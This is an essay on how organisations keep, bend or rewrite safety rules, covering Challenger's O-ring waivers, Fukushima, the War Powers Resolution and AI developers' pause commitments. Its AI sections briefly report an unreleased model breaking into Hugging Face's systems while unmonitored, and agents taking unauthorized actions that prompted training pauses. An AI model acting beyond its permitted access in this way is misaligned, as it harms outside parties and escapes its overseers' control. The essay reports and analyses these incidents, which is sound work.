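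Mulloy based his rationale for the waivers on the leak check, in which technicians pumped air between the rings after assembling a joint. At 100 pounds per square inch, putty in the joint could hide a ring that was not sealing, and he thought this had happened in April. At 200 pounds, the air would always blow through the putty and reveal a bad ring. But it also left holes in the putty that could direct jets of hot gas at the ring, so the check that justified the waivers probably made the erosion more common. The Rogers Commission found problems with nozzle rings on 12% of flights at the original pressure, 56% after the first increase and 88% after the second.

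People also disagreed about what the constraint required. Mulloy told the commission that it meant his team had to "address the observations" at the review before each flight. Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, thought it barred any launch until everyone agreed the problem was under control. Mulloy's reading is much weaker, because it would let a team discuss a problem before every flight without ever fixing it.

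Nobody seems to have signed the last waiver. In December 1985 Thiokol proposed closing the problem, and Russell said it did so at Marshall's request. In January someone marked the problem closed in the tracking system. Mulloy called this an error and said the constraint still applied, but nobody raised the constraint at the review because the system showed no open problem. The Rogers Commission found that the senior managers responsible for the launch knew about neither the constraint nor the six earlier waivers.

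Refusing the waivers would have kept Challenger on the ground that January, but it might not have led to a fix for the joint that failed. The constraint applied to the nozzle joint, but the gas escaped through a field joint, which connects two of the booster's main segments. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked why Mulloy had not put a constraint on the field joint too, since the failure in April had cast doubt on the whole analysis. He answered that erosion of a secondary ring was new, and that the field joints had shown nothing as serious.

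### Did danger become normal?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident because she expected to find misconduct. In an account quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she says she changed her mind after choosing three of the most controversial apparent rule violations and finding that each was "completely in accordance with NASA rules". A waiver, for example, was a formal procedure with paperwork, although the commissioners investigating the accident seemed to think it meant that someone had dismissed a requirement.

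In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Diane Vaughan described a process she called the *normalisation of deviance*. Engineers found unexpected damage, analysed it and concluded that the shuttle could fly safely. When it did, that damage became part of the experience they compared the next flight with. Each step was only slightly worse than the one before, so none looked reckless.

But safe flights are weak evidence about a rare failure. If the rings had a 1 in 25 chance of destroying the shuttle on any flight (an invented figure), six flights in a row would still return safely 78% of the time (0.96⁶).

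Some evidence counts against Vaughan's account. The commission found that Marshall had broken a NASA requirement by not reporting the constraint to the shuttle programme's managers, so not everyone was following the rules. Some engineers never came to see the damage as normal. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, at Thiokol, warned his vice-president in writing that a similar failure in a field joint could kill the crew. His colleague Robert Ebeling thought the company should stop shipping motors, but admitted he had not told the right people. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the explanation was managers using their power to overrule engineers, not culture.

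Perrow's explanation fits the night before the launch better, while Vaughan's fits the preceding years. That night, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation without the engineers' agreement. But even Boisjoly told the commission that he had been comfortable with flying under normal circumstances, meaning conditions for which they had data.

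### Two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994

Mulloy's waivers at least left records that investigators could count. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq after mistaking them for Iraqi helicopters. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the military investigations, reports that all 26 people aboard died. Air Force controllers were watching the area from a radar aircraft. According to The National Interest's *Tragedy*, the day's orders gave no details of the helicopter flight, and the controllers did not tell the fighter pilots about it.

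In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an Army officer, traced the accident to small local habits. Fighters were supposed to sweep the zone before other aircraft entered, but the helicopters often went in first. Inside the zone, the helicopter crews stayed on a different radio frequency from the fighters and used an identification code meant for flights outside it. These habits caused no trouble on most days because the two groups had little contact with each other.

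Snook called this "practical drift". Planners write rules for days when the units depend on each other. On ordinary days each unit adjusts the rules to suit its own work, and nothing goes wrong. When the units do depend on each other, each still expects the others to follow the written rules. The fighter pilots had reason to treat an aircraft already in the zone as hostile, because friendly aircraft were supposed to wait for the sweep.

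Suppose a pilot has four independent ways to recognise a friendly helicopter: the day's orders, the radio, the identification code and its appearance. If each fails one time in ten (an invented figure), all four fail together once in 10,000 encounters. If local habits disable the first three, the pilot must rely on appearance alone and will make a mistake once in ten encounters. Nobody notices the added risk until a fighter pilot meets an unexpected helicopter.

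Leveson, Allen and Storey attribute the same accident to inadequate control over safety at each level of the organisation. Their explanation is compatible with Snook's, but the two suggest different remedies. Snook's explanation makes drift seem almost unavoidable where units work apart. If Leveson and colleagues are right, commanders could have caught the drift by regularly comparing what crews did with the written orders.

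### Seawater at Fukushima, 2011

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 left the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan without normal cooling. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) report *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit Seawater Injection Timeline and Discontinuance* records that around noon the next day the plant's superintendent, Masao Yoshida, ordered preparations to pump seawater into the Unit 1 reactor, and that TEPCO's president approved them. A fire engine had almost finished injecting about 80,000 litres of fresh water when Yoshida ordered the switch to seawater at 14:54. At 15:36 the reactor building exploded and damaged the hoses, according to TEPCO.

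Workers finally began pumping seawater at 19:04. About twenty minutes later, TEPCO's headquarters told Yoshida to stop. Prime Minister Naoto Kan had raised the possibility of seawater restarting the nuclear chain reaction, and the company acted on its impression of what he wanted. Kan later denied that he or his government had ordered a halt.

Yoshida told his workers to disregard the order he was about to give, then ordered them to stop injecting seawater, The Japan Times (2011) reported, citing government and company sources. The workers kept pumping. TEPCO announced in May that the injection had stopped for nearly an hour, but five days later it said there had been no interruption, which The Japan Times (2011) called an apparent flip-flop. The company had learned the truth by questioning Yoshida, who said he had come forward because of an international investigation (*TEPCO continued seawater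 injection at reactor without interruption*, Hiroshima Peace Media Center).

This was an override to the workers beside him, but it was also a workaround, because headquarters thought he was obeying. The override and the workaround should be judged separately.

Yoshida had good reasons to continue pumping. The reactor needed water, the fresh water had nearly run out, and the company's president had approved seawater that day. Headquarters had no new technical finding to support its order to stop. About half an hour later, Kan heard that seawater would not restart the reaction and directed the pumping to resume. Obeying the order might therefore have done little harm, but Yoshida could not have known that.

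The concealment is harder to defend. People in Tokyo could have misread the reactor's condition because they had a false record of how much water had gone in. The public also heard for several days that the prime minister might have made the crisis worse by causing a halt that never happened. Yoshida may have hidden the override because he had no safe way to declare it within the organisation and feared that an open refusal would bring a firmer order or his removal.

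### A rule that allows its own breach

Under the US aviation regulation 14 CFR 91.3, the pilot in command has final authority over the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any of the general flight rules in Part 91, but only "to the extent required to meet that emergency". A pilot who does so must send the FAA a written report if the agency asks for one.

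Those flying rules normally limit aircraft to 250 knots below 10,000 feet. A captain with smoke in the cabin may fly faster to reach a runway sooner. The captain still may not break rules when doing so would not help, and the speed limit applies again on the next flight. The captain can tell air traffic control what the aircraft is doing, so controllers can move other traffic out of the way. By contrast, the Black Hawk crews' habits were dangerous largely because the fighter pilots did not know about them.

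The clause depends on the pilot's honesty about what counts as an emergency. Pilots have to file a report only if the FAA asks for one, so nobody can tell from the reports alone how often pilots use the power. Rule writers can also withhold this power for particular acts, as the Air Force did for launching a missile without a valid order.

### What counts as "hostilities"?

Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in 1973 to regain some control over presidents who go to war without a declaration. Anderson (2026) explains in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days* that a president must report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into "hostilities", or into a situation where the circumstances clearly indicate that hostilities are imminent. The president must stop using those forces within 60 days of when the report arrived or was due, whichever is earlier, unless Congress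 has authorised the operation. The president can take up to 30 more days if withdrawing the troops safely requires it.

The limit applies automatically, so Congress can end an unauthorised war by doing nothing. But the law does not define "hostilities". According to Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026), the House committee that drafted the law chose the word because it was broader than "armed conflict", and meant it to cover a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired. In 1975, the State Department gave Congress a narrower definition that required American units to be actively exchanging fire with hostile ones.

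When the 60 days ran out during NATO's bombing of Libya in 2011, the Obama administration argued that the American part of the operation was not "hostilities". It relied on four points together:

- The mission was limited, and American forces were supporting NATO.
- American forces faced little danger, partly because there were no ground troops.
- The fighting was unlikely to escalate.
- The United States was using limited means, mainly strikes on air defences and by drones.

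The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel disagreed, and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved a text stating that these operations were hostilities. In ordinary English, a country that bombs another is engaged in hostilities with it, even if the other country can't shoot back. The administration's argument still has some force if the law's purpose is to keep Americans out of another Vietnam.

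The second Trump administration took this reasoning further in November 2025, during its strikes on boats that it accused of carrying drugs. A senior official said the law was about putting American service members in harm's way, and that the boats' crews were too far away to endanger them. On that reading, a more one-sided attack is less likely to count as hostilities. Just Security objects that the administration had reported the same kind of strike to Congress in September, and that hostilities were the only ground for reporting that fit the facts.

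### The clock in the Iran war

The war with Iran in 2026 was too large for the Libya argument, so the administration argued that the hostilities had ended.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the war began |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States begins its strikes | 0 |
| 2 March | President Trump reports to Congress | 2 |
| 7 April | He orders a ceasefire | 38 |
| 13 April | The US Navy begins blockading Iran | 44 |
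| 1 May | The 60-day limit arrives, and he writes to Congress that hostilities "have terminated" | 62 |
| 7 July | American strikes resume | 129 |

The best argument for the administration is that the law requires a president to stop fighting, and this president had stopped. If a ceasefire on day 38 could not satisfy the limit, a president would have less reason to agree to one. President Reagan set a precedent by treating clashes with Iran in 1987 and 1988 as separate incidents, and President Biden did the same with several rounds of strikes on Iranian-backed militias. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators the clock could "pause or stop" during a ceasefire, according to Axios' *Trump declares hostilities with Iran "terminated"* (2026).

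Katherine Yon Ebright, a war powers lawyer at the Brennan Center, replied that nothing in the law suggests the clock can pause or end early (Fortune, 2026). Anderson objects more specifically that the law also covers imminent hostilities, and that a blockade works by threatening force. On 19 April, an American warship fired on an Iranian-flagged vessel to disable it, and Marines seized it. Trump wrote on 1 May that there had been no "exchange of fire" since the ceasefire, which might be literally true if the vessel did not fire back, but he did not mention the blockade. Earlier administrations that divided a conflict into separate incidents also reported each one to Congress, but Anderson found no public report about the blockade or the seizure.

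The blockade makes the administration's reading hard to accept. If the ships had left in April, the claim that one conflict had ended and another began in July would be fairly defensible.

Trump sent Congress a new letter dated 10 July, which his administration saw as starting another 60 days, according to The Straits Times' *Trump sends Congress formal notice that Iran conflict has resumed*. Counting from 9 July, when the report was due, the second 60-day period ended on 7 September, 191 days after the war began. Under that reading, a president who paused before each deadline could fight indefinitely. Jewish Insider's *Democrats denounce Trump’s return to Iran war* (2026) reported that Senator Tim Kaine argued the conflict had never stopped, even during the ceasefire.

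Trump has also called the time limit unconstitutional, although the Office of Legal Counsel accepted in 1980 that Congress could impose one. Relying on that claim in his May letter would have meant openly overriding the law. He wrote instead that the hostilities had ended, which let him claim to be obeying it.

Neither the courts nor Congress has settled the question. Courts have dismissed earlier lawsuits over the limit without deciding what it means, though Anderson thinks a future case has a somewhat better chance. In June both houses of Congress passed a resolution directing Trump to withdraw, but he ignored it, according to Murray's *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump’s war in Iran*. Such resolutions do not go to the president to sign or veto, and most lawyers think a 1983 Supreme Court decision made them unenforceable. The Senate rejected similar measures by 49 votes to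 50 in September and by 48 to 51 in November, after midterm elections in which voters named the war among their main concerns (CBS News' *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*).

### Judging a departure without hindsight

Vaughan warns that outsiders see the O-ring damage as an obvious danger signal because they know how the story ended. The temperature records are a useful test of how far that excuses NASA. On the night before the launch, managers looked at the flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern between 53°F and 75°F. The Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage:

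| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage to field joints |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be spread at random among the 24. The chance that they would include all four of the coldest is

C(20, 3) / C(24, 7) = 1,140 / 346,104 ≈ 1 in 300

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k flights from n. The commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results, which weakens this figure somewhat. It is also unclear, as Aerossurance points out, how much of the data anyone had gathered in one place. So it may be unfair to blame the managers for missing the pattern. But they did know that the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F and that the forecast was for temperatures in the twenties. Nobody needed statistics, or hindsight, to see that past flights could not show how the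 rings would behave.

The waivers look weak for a similar reason. NASA had accepted erosion based on a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches, then found 0.171 inches in a nozzle joint. Mulloy's explanation was that the calculation applied only if the primary ring sealed. That may be correct, but the failure to seal was itself a surprise, and Mulloy both imposed the constraint and decided whether to waive it. A sounder waiver would have specified in advance what result would end it and assigned someone else to check.

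Yoshida also judged his own case, but he had only minutes to do it, and his departure ended when the conflicting order was lifted. If the seawater had restarted the chain reaction, people would probably remember him as reckless, though his reasons would have been the same. Mulloy had six months between imposing the constraint and the last launch, long enough to ask his superiors whether they agreed.

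## AI companies' promises to stop, and who can rewrite them

When a company promises to stop work on a dangerous AI model, it writes the promise, tests the model, judges the result and can change the promise afterwards. It therefore has even more freedom than Mulloy had over the O-ring waivers.

Several leading AI developers have published promises to stop, and most take a similar form. The company picks an ability that could do great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and defines a threshold level of that ability. If tests show that a new model reaches the threshold, the company holds back training or release until certain safeguards exist. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has published a template for developers, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), which draws mainly on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

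### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers AI abilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at Critical could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

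The company sets in advance a score on automated tests that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. If a model gets that score, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests are. The trigger is therefore partly a rule and partly a standard, because a fixed score starts the review but deciding whether the model has reached the threshold takes judgement.

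| Step | Who takes it |
|---|---|
| Write the thresholds | OpenAI, with the advisory group approving the analysis behind them |
| Run the tests | OpenAI, with outside testers when it thinks a release warrants them |
| Judge whether a model has crossed a threshold | The advisory group |
| Decide what to do | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates |
| Review the decision | A committee of the board; the board can reverse the decision |
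| Change the text | The chief executive or the designated person, after hearing from the advisory group |

The company's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and can act without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". An officer in a missile crew can stop that crew from launching by refusing, but the advisory group's refusal stops a decision only if the chief executive or the board agrees with it.

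### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Duffy and Eadicicco write in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that the policy required the company to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them and keep them safe. Semafor calls this a binary trigger. Anthropic removed it in version 3.0, in February 2026. The company now publishes a safety roadmap, which it described as "public goals that we will openly grade our progress towards" rather than hard commitments.

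Anthropic's main reason for dropping its promise to pause was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). It had hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top", with rivals competing to have better safeguards, but now suggested that this had not happened. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote against "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Ulysses, who had his sailors bind him so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

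The change came in the same week that the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum over the company's limits on military uses of its models. Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between the two.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon", and that this would make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other's commitments later. He also thanked the company for saying so in advance and acknowledged that it had technically reserved the right to change the policy. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people who break promises should still be held accountable. Mowshowitz adds that almost nobody in the argument wanted the company to pause purely because it had once said it would.

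The charge is partly fair, because the promise had effects before Anthropic withdrew it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own frameworks, and lawmakers in California and New York later required developers to have one. It is less clear how many people relied on the pause commitment in particular, rather than on Anthropic's general reputation for care. Anthropic did follow the policy's terms, which allowed amendments. But a pause commitment is meant for times when stopping is expensive, and the power to amend it lets the company withdraw it just before it would apply.

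### When a rival goes first

The old policy already had a clause about competitors. Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reason given was that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did lower them, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

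OpenAI's framework has a similar clause with tighter conditions. OpenAI may lower its own requirements once it has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must admit it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's. Even so, those safeguards could fall almost to the level of the least careful developer's.

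Both clauses help a company that is behind. A company about to reach a threshold before anyone else could not cite a careless rival, so it would have to stop while the others caught up. On Mowshowitz's reading, version 3.0 changed this case, and Anthropic is now willing to reach the thresholds first unless others explicitly commit to hold back. The new text therefore removes the obligation to stop where stopping would have hurt the company most. Anthropic's complaint about competitors explains less of this change than it seems to, since the old text already dealt with some of them.

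### Best to make, but not best to keep

*Rules Rather than Discretion*, by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), calls a plan *time inconsistent* if it looks best when someone makes it but not when the time comes to carry it out. In one of their examples, a government does not want people to build houses on a flood plain, so it declares that it will never build dams to protect them. If people believe this, they build elsewhere. But people can see that once the houses are there, the government will find it better to build the dams than to let the houses flood. So they build on the flood plain and the government builds the dams, even though nobody has learned anything new or behaved irrationally.

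A promise to pause can go the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if every developer carries on and 4% if they all pause. If one careful company pauses alone, it is 11%, because the less careful ones take the lead. The company's promise persuades the others to pause with probability r. If the company always keeps its promise, the chance of a catastrophe is

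0.04r + 0.11(1 − r)

This is below 10% whenever r is more than 1/7, or about 14%. If r is one half, the promise lowers the risk to 7.5%, so it is worth making. But if the others refuse, keeping the promise raises the risk from 10% to 11%, so the company is better off breaking it. Rivals who foresee this have less reason to take the promise seriously, which lowers r.

In this example, a promise to pause only if the others do would be better still, with a risk of 7%, as long as it persuades them equally well. Mowshowitz likewise argues that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so. The weakness of such a promise is that no company will stop if each waits for the rest.

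Anthropic's change of mind is only partly a case of time inconsistency. The company says it learned that rivals would not follow its example, and dropping a plan because of new facts is not inconsistent. However, the clause about competitors shows that Anthropic had foreseen this possibility, and it was already predictable that a pause would put the leading company at a disadvantage.

Kydland and Prescott's remedy was to make rules slow to change. They suggested that Congress could pass economic rules that took effect only after two years, so that nobody could rewrite them to suit the moment. If changes to Anthropic's policy had taken even one year to come into force, the pause commitment would have lasted throughout 2026, though a mistaken commitment would have lasted just as long.

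### What "halt further development" required

In August 2026, OpenAI faced the strictest wording in its own framework over a model called Astra. The framework rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. A model also rates Critical if it can invent and carry out a complete new attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

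The framework lists the security controls required for a High model but not for a Critical one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, pointed out that the responses to Critical thresholds "are not yet specified". OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the text before any model reached Critical, but Astra seems to have reached it before the update.

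| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's view of Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet new security controls, and extended monitoring |
| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Continued some Astra training and tests, kept many others paused, and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | No new announcement | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
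| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Announced that its safeguards were good enough for release |

The first row comes from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the second from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and the other two from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

The designation was, if anything, cautious. Astra scored 100% on a test of known flaws, but OpenAI worried that some of them were in the model's training data, so it built another test from 20 flaws made public more recently. In expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks, though a strict reader might object that two systems are not "many".

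Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt depends largely on what "specified" means. On a generous reading, the company only had to state what safeguards a Critical model needs, and it had done so by the end of August. It had demanded stronger isolation of the computers that run the model's code, limits on network access, and monitoring of every use of Astra with software tools. The 1 September announcement has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish a standard, so the company may also have had a fuller one internally. On this reading, the duty to halt had ended before OpenAI declared Astra Critical.

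On a stricter reading, the duty began when Astra became capable enough, regardless of when OpenAI recognised this, and the company never fully halted, since some training and testing of Astra continued through August. The September announcement also mostly sets out aims, such as robustly preventing misuse, rather than a standard that someone else could check. None of the three posts mentions the instruction to halt or explains why a partial pause satisfied it.

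The stricter reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "halt", so OpenAI followed the framework's wording on development only if it had its standard ready by early August. Its conduct fits the framework's purpose better than its wording. OpenAI slowed down before it was sure, much as bomber crews start their engines on an uncertain warning, and the framework separately requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach Critical.

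OpenAI's practice on releases matches its written rule, but the rule is easy to follow because it lets the company release a Critical model once it judges that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. It acknowledged that this would also block some legitimate work on fixing flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

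### Pauses that no threshold forced

During a test in July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, for two weeks. This was OpenAI's best-known pause that summer, but the Critical threshold did not trigger it. The first model OpenAI placed at Critical was Astra, which played no part in the break-in, so the instruction to halt did not apply to the model that broke in.

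*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) cites the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that monitoring was not running on that model because OpenAI had underestimated it. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Judgement caught something that the trigger missed, but only after the harm had happened. A capability threshold is too narrow if models below it can also do damage, and it depends on the company's estimate of the model being right.

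Anthropic publicly reached a different judgement in mid-August, saying that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because pausing some training is not the same as pausing the most capable models. But an outsider in August could not have told from Anthropic's policy whether a pause was due.

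The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before going back, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). No fixed condition had triggered the reassignment itself.

In late September OpenAI halted the rollout of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November Anthropic halted the general release of new advanced models until its safeguards caught up, and moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that no incident prompted the six-week delay, which came eleven days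 after the company's stock market debut. *Anthropic amână dezvoltarea următorului model AI și cere reguli mai stricte*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if it has not made enough progress.

These decisions are evidence that a company can stop without a fixed trigger. According to Mowshowitz, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, many observers expected it to do nothing that would interfere much with its business plans, but a halt to new releases just after a stock market debut does interfere with them.

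The 2026 pauses are weaker evidence that judgement can replace triggers. Outsiders hear about the pauses that companies announce, but rarely about those that staff requested and managers refused. Most of the 2026 pauses followed break-ins that had already harmed someone, but a threshold is meant to prompt action earlier. The companies also slowed down at roughly the same time, so none of them fell far behind its main rival. Anthropic gave concern about falling behind as its reason for dropping its promise.

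Nobody can easily catch a company breaking a rule of this kind, either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds that his company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. No outside test can measure what the company believes. One of his November measures is easier to check. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. An inspector could verify the wait from the dates, though someone must still decide which models are new and capable enough to count.

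### A deficit limit with a court behind it

A company can't rewrite a rule once it is law, but governments can also find a promise inconvenient. The EU's treaties limit a government's annual deficit to 3% of the country's economic output. In 1997, largely at Germany's urging, the member states adopted a pact to enforce the limit. In November 2003 both Germany and France were over it. The European Commission, which monitors the limit, recommended moving both countries a step closer to penalties.

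The decision belonged to the member states' finance ministers. Each country could vote on the other's case but not on its own. The recommendations failed to get enough votes, and the ministers instead declared the procedure suspended. The Commission took them to court. In *Commission v Council* (2004), the European Court of Justice held that ministers could decline to adopt a recommendation but could not suspend the procedure in a way the rules did not provide for. It annulled that part of their decision. Neither country paid a fine, and in 2005 the member states revised the pact to take more circumstances into account.

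The resemblance to the AI companies is fairly close. The strongest members had wanted a strict rule, but when it applied to them, the ministers who could enforce it loosened it. Unlike an AI company, the ministers faced a separate body that measured the deficits and could sue, and a court that could rule that they had broken the procedure but could not make them want to enforce the rule. They ended up changing the rule openly.

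### What evaluators and statutes would change

Outside evaluators could do part of the Commission's job. In September Anthropic committed to giving some of them employee-like access, and Amodei says they have begun work. They could check whether a company ran its tests, whether a model passed a threshold, and whether an announced pause took place. In August 2026 they might have settled whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but these cover the model's behaviour and how well people can monitor it, not the company's compliance with its own framework. An evaluator who finds a breach also needs permission to publish it, and even then cannot stop the company from amending its framework.

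California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and a breach can lead to a fine. But each developer still chooses most of the content and can rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes a justification for any material change. Under a law like this, Anthropic could have dropped its pause commitment in much the same way. If OpenAI relies on the Preparedness Framework to satisfy the law, a court could decide what "halt further development" means.

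Amodei proposes going further, with mandatory risk assessments, tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, evaluators inside the companies, and limits on how fast AI can speed up its own development. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both points, though he considers even Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate.

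A law that binds every developer would also weaken the argument that a careful company only hands the lead to a careless one, at least among the companies it covers. Amodei seems to give that argument considerable weight. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period on its own, but he would like the law to require 60 to 90 days for everyone, roughly four to six times as long.

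## Designs that keep a rarely used rule in working order

A law can stop a company from quietly deleting a safety rule, but the rule may still fail when it applies. Staff may misjudge what is happening, need a step the rule leaves out, or record a check they didn't make. Nuclear engineers, NASA, emergency planners and surgeons have tried to prevent such failures, and accident inquiries and hospital records provide some evidence about their methods. Other safeguards, such as expiry dates and outside approval, are supported mostly by argument.

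### Responding to symptoms

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began escaping from the reactor. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, because it showed the command sent to the valve, not its position. The operators saw a high water level in one part of the system, concluded there was too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that mechanical faults had started the accident and human errors had made it much worse.

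Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, explains that the procedures of the time made workers diagnose the cause of an accident before they could tell which steps to take. Even after a correct diagnosis, the procedures gave little help if the equipment they called for was broken. The industry then moved towards procedures that start from measurements. In simplified form, the two kinds differ like this:

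| | Event-based | Symptom-based |
|---|---|---|
| What operators ask first | What has gone wrong? | Is the water close to boiling at its present pressure? |
| What they do next | If there is a leak, follow the leak procedure | If it is, keep pumping water in, whatever the cause |
| At Three Mile Island | They did not recognise the leak, so they did not follow the right procedure | Temperature and pressure readings would have called for more water |

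In 1980, Strategic Air Command's trigger was any indication of attack. An officer could also observe that, but a faulty chip set it off when there was no attack. So designers still have to choose the right measurement. The valve light was a poor measurement because a valve can stick after receiving a command. Temperature and pressure are better because they show the state of the water.

The main drawback is that different accidents can produce the same symptoms, a concern that *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* raises. A broken steam pipe, for example, also lowers the pressure, because it cools the reactor too quickly. Adding a lot of cold water can then strain the reactor vessel. Suppose, with invented figures, that operators diagnose 90% of accidents correctly and read the symptoms correctly in 98%. If the usual response to the symptoms is wrong for 5%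 of accidents, operators who follow symptoms act correctly about 93% of the time (0.98 × 0.95), slightly more often than those who diagnose. If it is wrong for 10%, they act correctly about 88% of the time, slightly less often than those who diagnose.

The new procedures therefore still required operators to do some diagnosis. According to the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, operators first check that the automatic safety systems have worked, then follow a fixed sequence of questions to select a procedure. Combustion Engineering, a reactor builder, combined the two approaches in guidelines it called "event-function oriented".

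*Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines* concludes only that the newer approaches could "in theory" produce effective guidelines. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to compare the two kinds by their results. The argument for the change is still strong, because Three Mile Island showed in detail how a wrong diagnosis can lead trained operators to do the opposite of what the reactor needs.

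### Printing the reason with the rule

No list of symptoms or events covers everything, so people also need guidance for cases that the writers missed. NASA's method was to print its reasons under its rules. In NASA's *Joint Shuttle-ISS Operational Flight Rules Annex* (2007), written for one shuttle mission, a rule on choosing a landing site reverses the usual order of preference when the shuttle is "compromised":

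| Preference | Normal landing | Compromised shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| First | Kennedy, Florida | Northrup, New Mexico |
| Second | Edwards, California | Edwards |
| Third | Northrup | Kennedy |

NASA normally prefers to land the shuttle at Kennedy because it can prepare it for the next flight more easily there. But a shuttle that goes out of control could kill people on the ground, so a compromised shuttle has to use safer approaches. These cut the risk to the public to about a tenth of that from the riskiest approach to Kennedy.

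The rule lists six conditions that make a shuttle compromised, among them a fuel leak that might ignite, a jammed control surface and serious heat-shield damage. In the rationale, NASA accepts that it cannot list every possibility. During the flight, controllers may assess any other failure that is known before the shuttle leaves orbit and significantly raises the risk of losing control on the way down.

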